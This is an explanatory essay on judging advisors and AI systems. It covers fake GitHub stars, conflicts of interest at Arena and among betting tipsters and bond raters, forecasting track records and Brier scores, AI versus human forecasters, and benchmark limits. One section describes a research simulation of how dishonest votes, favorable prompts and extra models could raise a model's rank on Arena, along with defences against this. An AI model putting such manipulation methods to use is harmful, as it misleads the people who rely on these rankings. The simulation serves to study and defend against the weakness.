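In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues looked for bought stars on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Their software searched records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did little except star projects, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. Suspected fake stars surged in 2024. Most of them promoted short-lived projects that contained malicious software, but AI projects were among the most common of the rest.

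The fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months, and after that they seemed to have the opposite effect. A developer choosing between two AI tools should therefore be most suspicious of a sudden burst of stars on a new project.

### How far a dishonest campaign could move an AI ranking

Arena's votes are harder to fake than stars because the voter doesn't know which model wrote which answer. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Leaderboard Hacking* how much a dishonest campaign could still achieve. They used about 100,000 votes Arena had released, covering 55 models, and tried to raise each model's ranking in turn.

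Researchers simulated adding dishonest votes, honest votes on prompts that happened to suit a model, and other models that made it look better. They allowed up to 10,000 new votes or prompts, about 10% of the dataset, and up to ten new models.

| Method | Largest rise | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes, with the best choice calculated each time | 20 places | 23 models could rise more than 10 places |
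| Dishonest votes, by a simple rule | 15 places | 21 models could rise more than 10 places |
| Favorable prompts | 15 places | Several models could reach the top five |
| Extra models | 15 places | Most gains were 1 to 7 places |
| Extra models and favorable prompts together | 45 places | 9 models could rise more than 10 places |

The 45-place rise is extreme, since only nine models gained more than ten places from the same combination. It involved no dishonest votes.

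Moving up only two or three places took far fewer dishonest votes, under 2,000, and with favorable prompts ranks began to change after about 500. Models rose most easily when they were just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores, because a few extra points carried them past several rivals at once. The models in fourth to eighth place on Arena formed such a cluster in mid-November.

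Extra models can distort a ranking even when nobody is trying to cheat. Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data and found that a family's presence moved some unrelated models by as much as four places. Claude models had the strongest effect, probably because the leading one was in the most battles. Some of these shifts also appeared when the same number of random battles was removed, so they were partly noise.

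#### From 100,000 votes to nine million

Arena's text ranking is far bigger than the simulated one. When Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, the number of manipulated votes needed for a given rise grew roughly in proportion. If the same proportion held for the 9.2 million votes Arena had in November, 10% would be about 920,000 votes and 2% about 185,000. Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the dataset and probably easier to manipulate.

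The total number of votes is a poor guide to how secure a new model's rank is. Gemini 4 Carbon's narrow lead in November rested on so few votes that a few dozen extra losses would have erased it. However, anyone trying to cast those votes would have had to go through many other battles before meeting Carbon that often.

How easily added votes can change the leader also depends on the size of its lead. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that adding nine well-chosen votes to their main Arena dataset changed the leader. None of the additions they tried changed the leader in Arena's data on image questions or web development, even at 5% of the dataset.

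Dishonest voters would also need to recognize which model wrote an answer. In a test where a quarter of the answers came from the model they were looking for, Fleisig and colleagues identified most open-weight models with more than 80% precision, but three OpenAI models with only about 40% to 50%. Their main results assume that the voter can always identify the model.

The researchers did not try any of this on a live ranking, for ethical reasons. The simulation therefore shows a weakness but is not evidence that anyone has exploited it on Arena.

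### Defences for a voting site

Arena already screens for bots and discards answers in which a model gives its name. Some of its defences came from *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Arena's founders Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang. A site can also require logins, which makes it harder for one person to pose as many. About half of Arena's users were logged in by late 2025, according to Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Angelopoulos.

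Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices nearly always help the same model. Honest votes help a given model in some battles and hurt it in others, so a long one-sided record is suspicious. They also suggest preventing people from viewing many battles and voting only where it helps their chosen model. A campaign that spread its votes across many people, or mixed them with honest ones, would still be hard to spot. Arena invites visitors in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like, which brings in more data but gives a determined person more influence.

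None of this would catch someone who votes honestly on carefully chosen prompts. One remedy is to sort prompts into groups, such as languages, and give each group equal weight, so that many Hungarian prompts couldn't outweigh everything else. But if a site had 10,000 votes in English and 20 in Scots, each Scots vote would count 500 times as much as an English one, and a few dozen votes could control a whole group. The site would have to merge small groups or give them less weight. Fleisig and colleagues also describe a formula that gives similar prompts and answers less weight as they become more numerous, but they have not tested it.

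#### A voting rule from Nauru

A site can counter extra models by limiting how many similar ones a developer submits or by changing how it counts votes. The ordinary Borda count treats every step up a voter's list as equal. Under the variant used in Nauru, a Pacific island state, first place is worth one point, second place a half, third place a third, and so on. An extra candidate near the bottom of the list changes very little under this system. Researchers have documented tactical voting and nomination in nearby Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections. These tactics seem to work far less well in Nauru.

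Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea by giving more weight to wins by stronger models. In their best version, the largest rise a model got from extra models fell from 15 places to 8, although the average model's best rise went up slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Applying the new weights in full worked worse, as the largest rise was 12 places and the average model's best rise was 4.39. The researchers chose the best version by testing several on the same votes, so it might do less well on new ones.

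### Tipsters who earn when followers lose

A ranking or recommendation can also be unreliable because of who pays for it. Many betting tipsters charge their followers nothing and instead earn money as affiliates, by sending customers to a bookmaker through a special link. In *Affiliate marketing of sports betting* (2020), Houghton, Moss and Casey describe two common arrangements, in which the bookmaker pays the affiliate either a fixed fee for each new customer or a share of the money the customer loses. Contracts usually call the second a share of "net revenue", roughly what customers stake minus what they win.

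Suppose a tipster gets 30% of followers' losses, and a follower stakes $100 a week. If the tips are single bets on which the bookmaker keeps 5% on average, the follower loses $260 a year and the tipster earns $78. If the tipster instead recommends accumulators, which combine several bets and pay out only if all of them win, both amounts rise. With four of these bets combined, the bookmaker keeps about 18.5%, because 0.95⁴ is about 0.815. The follower then loses about $965 a year, and the tipster earns about $289.

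The tipster therefore earns nearly four times as much from the worse advice. A tipster whose followers made a profit overall would earn no commission. Accumulators also produce occasional big wins, which make good advertisements.

The contracts reward tipsters when their followers lose, but they don't show that anyone picks losing bets on purpose. Tipsters don't need to, since the average bet loses money anyway. Followers who lose too quickly may also give up, which gives tipsters some reason to be careful. A fixed fee removes the direct reward for losses but still pays tipsters to recruit people who would be better off not betting.

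A tipster who charges a subscription has a better reason to want followers to win than one who gives tips for free. But followers rarely know which kind of tipster they have, and the free kind is usually more popular.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They used to sell these grades to investors, who wanted them to be accurate. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For those four years, the two biggest agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

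*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P also started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out many other explanations, because a recession or a change in companies' finances would have affected both agencies' ratings of the same bond. S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality. If S&P had become more generous for other reasons, its ratings should have risen on all bonds.

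Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too harsh before, and issuers who pay may share more information with the agency. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found evidence that issuer-paid ratings contained more information about the companies' prospects. These ratings could be both more informative and too high, since an agency that learns more about a company can still inflate its rating.

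### Arena's customers

Arena is free for the public but charges the companies whose models it ranks. LMArena's *AI Evaluations* describes a paid service that the company introduced in September 2025. AI developers and other businesses pay for detailed reports on how models perform with Arena's users, samples of the users' feedback, and guaranteed delivery dates.

The service's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $30 million in December. In June 2026, Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months* that it had passed $100 million. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its valuation in January was $1.7 billion.

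The Information's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. Arena has not published what each pays. The Next Web reports that customers pay based on usage, so a developer unhappy with its rank could cut its spending without waiting for a contract to end.

Strictly independent evaluation means testing by a body that neither builds the system nor depends on its builder for income. Arena doesn't meet the second condition for its customers' models. Yet in its October funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena says that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it is taking on this role.

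#### The founders' reply

Angelopoulos says money cannot affect the ranking. In the interview with Latent Space, he calls the public leaderboard a charity and says no one can pay to have a model added or removed. LMArena also promised to evaluate every released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest" and offered flexible pricing to nonprofit institutions and developers of open-weight models.

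The comparison with credit ratings partly supports this reply. An analyst at a rating agency can bias a judgment without anyone noticing, but Arena's scores come from a formula applied to votes by people who have no stake in its revenue. The results also don't look as if customers had bought them. OpenAI did poorly on the November leaderboard, and Arena marked down some of Google's models in its factuality ranking, though both companies are customers.

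Arena's commercial reason to stay honest is weaker than it looks. Developers would stop advertising their ranks if the public stopped believing them, but rating agencies depended on their reputations too, and S&P's ratings still rose when issuers began to pay.

Competition may not help either. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that ratings became less accurate as a third agency, Fitch, won business from the other two, perhaps because issuers could switch agencies. Arena faces less of this pressure because its only direct rival, Yupp, closed in March 2026, according to The Next Web. But that also means no similar site has public votes to compare with Arena's.

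#### What money can buy without buying a score

A developer can benefit from paying Arena even if Arena keeps every promise. According to The Next Web, Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes for the same money as firms that supply human feedback for training models. A customer can learn from Arena's reports what users dislike, fix it, and then win more votes and rise in the ranking under the same rules as everyone else. Users also benefit if the fix makes answers more accurate, but only the customer benefits if it just makes them more appealing.

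Arena also makes decisions that affect scores without changing any votes. It chooses which models to retire, how often each one appears, whether style counts, and how much weight accuracy gets. It also runs the private tests that Singh and colleagues criticized. Each choice can be reasonable and still favor some developers. A company under pressure from a large customer could more easily change one of these choices in that customer's favor than falsify votes.

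### What outsiders can check

Arena publishes the software that calculates its scores, a log of changes to its methods, and a list of retired models. It also releases some of its data, which it says includes prompts, the pairs of models and the results of the votes, but not full conversations.

With these, anyone can confirm that the formula works as Arena says and find weaknesses in it. Fleisig, Oyarhoseini and their colleagues worked from released votes. Arena goes further and says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data, but it releases only "a fraction of the data", which is too little to confirm a close ranking.

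Suppose Arena released a random tenth of the votes behind the November leaderboard. Carbon's margin of error would grow from 10 points to about 32, more than the gap between first and tenth place. An outsider could detect an error of 100 points in a score but not one of 15 points, which was enough to separate first place from third.

Outsiders also can't see the votes Arena left out of the sample, so they have to trust that it chose the released votes fairly and that the votes it discarded as suspicious really were suspicious. Some older releases let researchers such as Chen and colleagues group votes by network address. Without that information, outsiders can't look for one person voting hundreds of times.

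Arena could solve much of this without publishing private conversations. It could let an outside auditor recalculate the scores from the complete records, and it could publish how many votes it discards for each model.

If Arena also said who its customers are and when they started paying, researchers could repeat the study of bond ratings. They would compare each developer's Arena scores with its results on a test that developers don't fund, before and after the developer became a customer. If new customers' Arena scores rose and their test results didn't, researchers would then need to find out whether those developers had become better at appealing to voters or Arena had started favoring its customers.

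## Judging advisors by their track record

A record of past predictions is harder to fake than a popularity signal, because an advisor can buy followers and stars but not the result of next month's election. People have long tested advisors this way. According to *Compromising improves forecasting*, Croesus, who ruled Lydia in the 6th century BC, sent messengers to ask seven oracles what he would be doing exactly 100 days after they left. He judged Delphi the most accurate because its oracle correctly said he would be making a stew of lamb and tortoise.

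According to the Greek historian Herodotus, King Croesus of Lydia tested oracles by asking each of them what he was doing on a date fixed in advance, when he had chosen to do something nobody was likely to guess. He was less careful when he later asked Delphi whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire, but the prophecy would have been correct whichever side was defeated.

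### What a useful record includes

To judge a track record, a reader needs to see every prediction, including the wrong ones. The swindler who emailed 1,024 people could show the last recipient a perfect record only because that person never saw the emails sent to the others. A tipster can hide failures on a smaller scale by deleting failed tips, or by running several accounts and promoting the luckiest.

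In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) repeats one founder's claim that his AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. If all the bets were fair, the chance of $35 ever growing that much would be at most about 1 in 57,000, however the system divided up the money. The gain is strong evidence of skill if this was the only account, but readers can't tell how many similar accounts lost their $35.

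Predictions also have to be on record before the event. This matters especially for AI models, which may already have had access to the result. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored slightly better than the typical superforecaster, one of a small group of unusually accurate forecasters Tetlock identified after his study of pundits. But the questions had already been resolved, and the system's developers acknowledged that some of its search results might have revealed the answers. They also tested it on 64 live markets, which they said were too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

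The wording of a question should settle what counts as a correct answer. The forecast "Tension will rise in Korea" is so vague that it can hardly be wrong. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* quotes a better question from a US government forecasting tournament, about whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014.

A success rate also means little without a baseline, the score someone could get with no particular skill. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says "dry" every day is right 90% of the time. For a betting tipster, the natural baseline is the bookmaker's odds.

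### Calibration and the Brier score

An advisor is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they call 70% likely occur. Good calibration overall can hide errors on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched what happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

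An advisor can also be perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at exactly those rates. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but far more informative.

The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the result *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

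$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The first weather forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.09.

Suppose two tipsters are each right on 6 of 10 events. One says 95% every time, which adds 0.0025 for each correct call and 0.9025 for each wrong one, for an average of about 0.36. The other says 60% every time, which adds 0.16 for each correct call and 0.36 for each wrong one, for an average of 0.24. The first tipster knows as much as the second but scores worse than someone who says 50% every time, who would average 0.25.

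If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but says *q*, the expected score is

$$(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

This expected score is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.27 by reporting 95%. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting their honest beliefs. They may still exaggerate if only first place is rewarded.

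In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, applies the score to a real election. It compares their predictions for 16 races with prices on the betting exchange Polymarket, as of the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished.

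Much of this lead came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won, but if he had lost, the lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket in the Democrats who won Ohio and Michigan, so a single national swing could explain much of their success.

### How many tips it takes to detect skill

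Suppose a tipster recommends even-money bets, and a follower wants to know whether the tipster is right 55% of the time or just guessing. The follower wants a test that a guesser would pass only 5% of the time and a 55% tipster would pass 80% of the time. The number of tips needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.842\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2\approx 616$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell curve values for the 5% and the 80%. To pass, the tipster has to get about 329 of the 616 tips right. At one tip a week, the test takes nearly 12 years.

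| Tipster's true success rate | Tips needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 3,900 |
| 55% | about 600 |
| 60% | about 150 |

Real bets are harder to judge because the bookmaker keeps a share. If a winning bet returns 1.91 times the stake, a tipster has to be right 52.4% of the time to break even. It takes about 2,200 tips to distinguish a tipster who is right 55% of the time from one who only breaks even.

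Getting eight out of ten tips right is weak evidence of skill. Suppose that among 1,000 tipsters, 50 are right 55% of the time and the rest guess. After ten tips, about 57 of them will have at least eight right, and about 52 of those will be guessers. Even the test with 616 tips would pass about 48 guessers along with 40 skilled tipsters, because there are so many more guessers.

Short winning runs attract followers anyway, partly because tipsters advertise their good months and say little about the others. New followers therefore tend to arrive just after a lucky spell, and the tips they receive usually do worse than the ones that attracted them.

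### Whether good forecasters stay good

Tournaments make it easier to tell skill from luck because everyone answers the same questions under the same rules. The tournament with the North Korea question began in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, invited five university-based teams to compete over four years. The Good Judgment Project won the first two rounds.

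The project found signs of skill. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that volunteers who reasoned better with numbers and patterns in tests at the start of the year made more accurate forecasts. Each year, training made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. If scores were all luck, neither reasoning ability nor training would affect them.

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between forecasters' scores in one year and the next at about 0.65. A forecaster who is two standard deviations better than average one year should be about 1.3 better than average the next. By contrast, measured returns on StockTwits did not persist at all.

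AI forecasters' scores also carry over to new questions. In spring 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament for 173 AI bots. It picked the ten that scored best on one set of questions and compared their combined forecasts on 99 other questions with those of ten professional human forecasters.

Teams of two to ten high-scoring bots finished about 2 points per question behind the professionals, and much larger teams did clearly worse. In the next round, the top ten bots finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 finished 12.08 behind (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Past scores were therefore a useful way to choose bots, at least within a season.

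Relying on the top bot alone was less effective than using a small team. In spring, the bot with the best score on the other questions finished 4.51 points behind the professionals, more than twice as far behind as the small teams.

### AI forecasters against people

Until 2025, the professionals usually beat the bots by a wide margin.

| Metaculus tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
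|---|---|
| Third quarter, 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter, 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter, 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter, 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic, so a score of −20 means that the professionals put roughly 22% more probability on what actually happened than the bots did. Neither gap in 2026 is large enough to distinguish from zero. In spring, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

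The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a separate test called ForecastBench. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a perfect forecaster would score 100 and someone who always says 50% would score 50. Superforecasters score 68.9 and the best specialized AI systems 68.8, which both correspond to a Brier score of about 0.097. Ordinary people score 62.8. Standard language models score just over 61, so someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for a forecast shouldn't expect superforecaster accuracy.

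The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It also noted that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though superforecasters do better in teams. It also points out that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions. GPT-4.5, an older model, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with those prices, so it may have done little more than copy them.

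A forecaster who copies the price is a good baseline for these questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters, found that 442 had done worse than the price and that none had clearly done better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters who knew nothing beyond the price would pass a 5% test by luck. The two that came closest to beating the price were an AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast.

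The objections weaken ForecastBench's comparison more than Metaculus's, which used new human forecasts. The best AI systems now seem about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus tournament. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

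### When the majority is wrong

Scores can show who was right only after the outcome is known. Before then, people often use a majority vote, which fails when most voters share the same mistake. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes also asking voters to predict how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than they predicted (the "surprisingly popular" method).

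One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't. Nobody knows whether it is, and at first both possibilities seem equally likely.

Each person treats their own hunch as evidence. People who lean towards yes see a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict that 78% of people will say yes (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). People who lean towards no put the chance at 20% and predict 66%. The average prediction is about 73% yes, but only 60% of people do say yes. "No" gets 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 27%, so the method picks "no".

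Every prediction lies between 60% and 90%, because nobody is sure which case is true. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes, more than anyone predicted, so the method would pick "yes". Asking people how confident they were didn't solve the problem in the experiment, because both sides were about equally confident.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, compared with 14% fewer on general knowledge. It also helped when art professionals judged whether a work was worth more than $30,000. On a $100,000 work, the average professional was right 30% of the time and the majority vote only 10%, because most of them assumed that an unfamiliar work was cheap. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that the method's advantage was not statistically significant for dermatologists judging skin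 lesions.

Predicting the future is a harder test. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tried the method on sports and elections and compared it with FiveThirtyEight, a website that used statistical models.

| Share of correct predictions | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
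| Football, students who knew most | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| US elections of 2018, people who knew most | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Among well-informed people, the method beat the majority only slightly, by 12.5 correct predictions out of 791 (a tie counts as half). Among the full group of students, it was less accurate than the majority. It also did worse among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, getting 71.8% of races right compared with the majority's 77.3%. Choosing participants by a knowledge test worked better than choosing them by how knowledgeable they said they were.

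The method could help people choose an advisor if a minority had checked the advisors' records and knew that most others hadn't. It can't help if nobody has good evidence. Supporters of an advisor could also cheat by understating how much support they expect their favorite to get. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with rewards that are highest for honest answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to combine answers from several AI models, and reports that it consistently beat standard methods.

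### Stale records, easy questions and advice nobody can score

A track record shows how an advisor performed in the past, which is a particular problem for AI models because developers replace them so often. But an AI system can build a new record quickly, since it can make hundreds of forecasts in a day. ForecastBench publishes preliminary results once 225 of a system's forecasts on certain data questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. Those results are weak evidence of how well the system predicts events years away.

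Forecasting skill can also become less useful as the world changes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that leading forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. A single miss at 5% could be chance, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that a good record on other subjects is a poor guide to accuracy about AI progress.

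Easy questions can make any forecaster look good. Harford contrasts an easy question, whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of October, with a harder one, whether Vladimir Putin will be Russia's president at the end of 2030. A forecaster who gives Scottish independence a 1% chance will almost certainly get a Brier score of 0.0001, which no honest forecaster could expect on the Putin question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes adjusting Brier scores for question difficulty, but comparing advisors on the same questions requires fewer assumptions.

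Advisors can also improve their averages by skipping questions. Metaculus discourages this by ranking bots on their total score. One bot in the spring tournament had a top-five average score but finished 41st because it answered only 51 of 297 questions.

The most serious problem is that much advice, such as a doctor's advice against an operation, never produces a result that can be scored. Alexander describes the same problem in policy. If a party wins an election and the economy then shrinks, voters can't see how it would have done under the other party, and an economy that was already weak may have helped the party win.

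The Forecasting Research Institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, so they can score an AI system's forecast of that decision's effect. Patients can't test a decision this way, but they can ask a surgeon for predictions that can be checked later, such as the chance of an infection within a month or of walking unaided by spring. A surgeon with a good record on these predictions is probably a better judge of how an operation will go, but may still recommend too many operations.

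## Choosing an AI system by tests instead of votes

Unlike a patient choosing a surgeon, someone choosing an AI system can give two systems the same task and compare the results. Other people have already made many such comparisons, in three main forms. A fourth option is for users to test the systems on their own tasks.

| Evidence | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with checkable answers | Correct answers to set questions | Some questions are faulty, or unlike the user's work |
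| Work graded by experts | Whether a professional would accept the result | It covers few tasks and one organization's standards |
| Behavior in real use | Users' reactions and recorded failures | Users approve of errors they can't see |
| The user's own trial | Results on the tasks the user cares about | Thirty tasks leave a lot to luck |

### Benchmarks and their answer keys

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. If a math problem has one right answer, a model gets no credit for a friendly tone, but voters are less strict. Jung and colleagues had two AI models mark the answers to math problems from Arena, and kept the 2,143 cases where the two markers agreed. In 23% of these cases, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one in only 74% of those. They made mistakes on problems about discounts, taxes and square roots, among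 others.

Benchmarks also contain errors. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites a review of widely used tests that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in MMLU Math to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

Faulty questions can put a worse model ahead of a better one. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 10 of them. One model gets 85 of the other 90 right and happens to match two of the key's wrong answers, so it scores 87. Another gets only 82 right but matches seven of the wrong answers, perhaps because its training data included the test, so it scores 89. Leading models often score within a point or two of each other, so a few faulty questions can decide their order.

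### Equal on benchmarks, unequal at work

Even a flawless benchmark would cover only tasks that someone can turn into questions with a fixed scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand to the standard it expects of its employees. On these tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more.

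None of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work.

So a benchmark rank is a proxy too. It is better than a vote for judging whether an answer is correct, but an employer who relied on the tie would have wrongly expected equally good research from both models. One likely reason for the gap is that a large part of a researcher's job is deciding what is worth finding out, and whoever writes a benchmark question has already decided that.

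The 17-point gap also comes from one employer's tasks and graders, so a firm that needs invoices sorted might find no difference between the two models, or a difference in the other direction.

Human votes and benchmarks also rank agents differently. Agents are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. *Computer Agent Arena* had people set tasks for two unnamed agents, watch both operate a computer, and vote. After about 2,200 votes on 12 agents, the ranking differed sharply from the order on fixed benchmarks. The votes depended mainly on whether the agent did the task correctly, but agents that interacted with the user and corrected their own mistakes gained extra support. With fewer than 400 votes per agent, each win rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so some of the reversals between agents with similar win rates could be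 due to chance.

### Good models, poor advice

A model can also do well in a test and then fail the person who uses it. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario from a set of ten written by doctors. Each person had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

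The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

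People using an AI model did no better than the control group on either question. They often left out details the model needed, and they didn't always use its correct suggestions.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a clinic that had looked only at the first row would have expected patients to get the condition right almost every time. Anyone choosing a system for other people should test it by having those people type their own questions.

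### Votes on one kind of task

Users who have no time to run a test can at least look at votes on tasks like theirs. In the data that Jung and colleagues studied, about 30% of prompts were about software development, and visitors had asked 205 times how many *r*'s are in "strawberry". Votes on these prompts are of little use to someone choosing a model to help with history lessons.

The researchers sorted the prompts into 53 categories and ranked the models in each. The ranking for questions about servers and data storage was almost the same as the overall one, with a correlation above 0.93, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

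Jung and colleagues then built a tool that lets people make their own leaderboard. Users pick categories, decide how much each should count, and can read the prompts behind a score. A company making a tutoring app could leave out programming and give more weight to school subjects. Ten people who work with AI models or study them tried the tool in 45-minute sessions, and their comments suggest that it makes rankings easier to question. The study did not test whether people who use the tool go on to choose better models.

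Narrow categories also contain fewer votes. The model minimax-m1 rose from 19th overall to first in math with 138 wins and 30 losses, a record that leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points on its win rate. It ranked only fourth for accuracy in math. Choosing the right category removes irrelevant questions, but the people voting in that category can still miss errors.

### How Agent Arena scores real work

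Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models without asking people to compare answers. In its agent mode, a visitor gives a whole task to one AI system, which can search the web, write files and run commands. Arena (2026) counted 160,480 such tasks in one week. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%.

Arena picks the model for each session at random and doesn't reveal its name, even afterwards. If visitors could choose, those with the hardest jobs might pick the strongest model, which would lower its score. Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of jobs, so a lasting difference in results should come from the model.

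Arena calls its method causal tracing. For each thing it measures, it estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with the average model. If we leave out the weights that correct for how often each model appears and make recent sessions count more, the estimate is

$$\hat{\tau}_m=\bar{Y}_m-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bar{Y}_j$$

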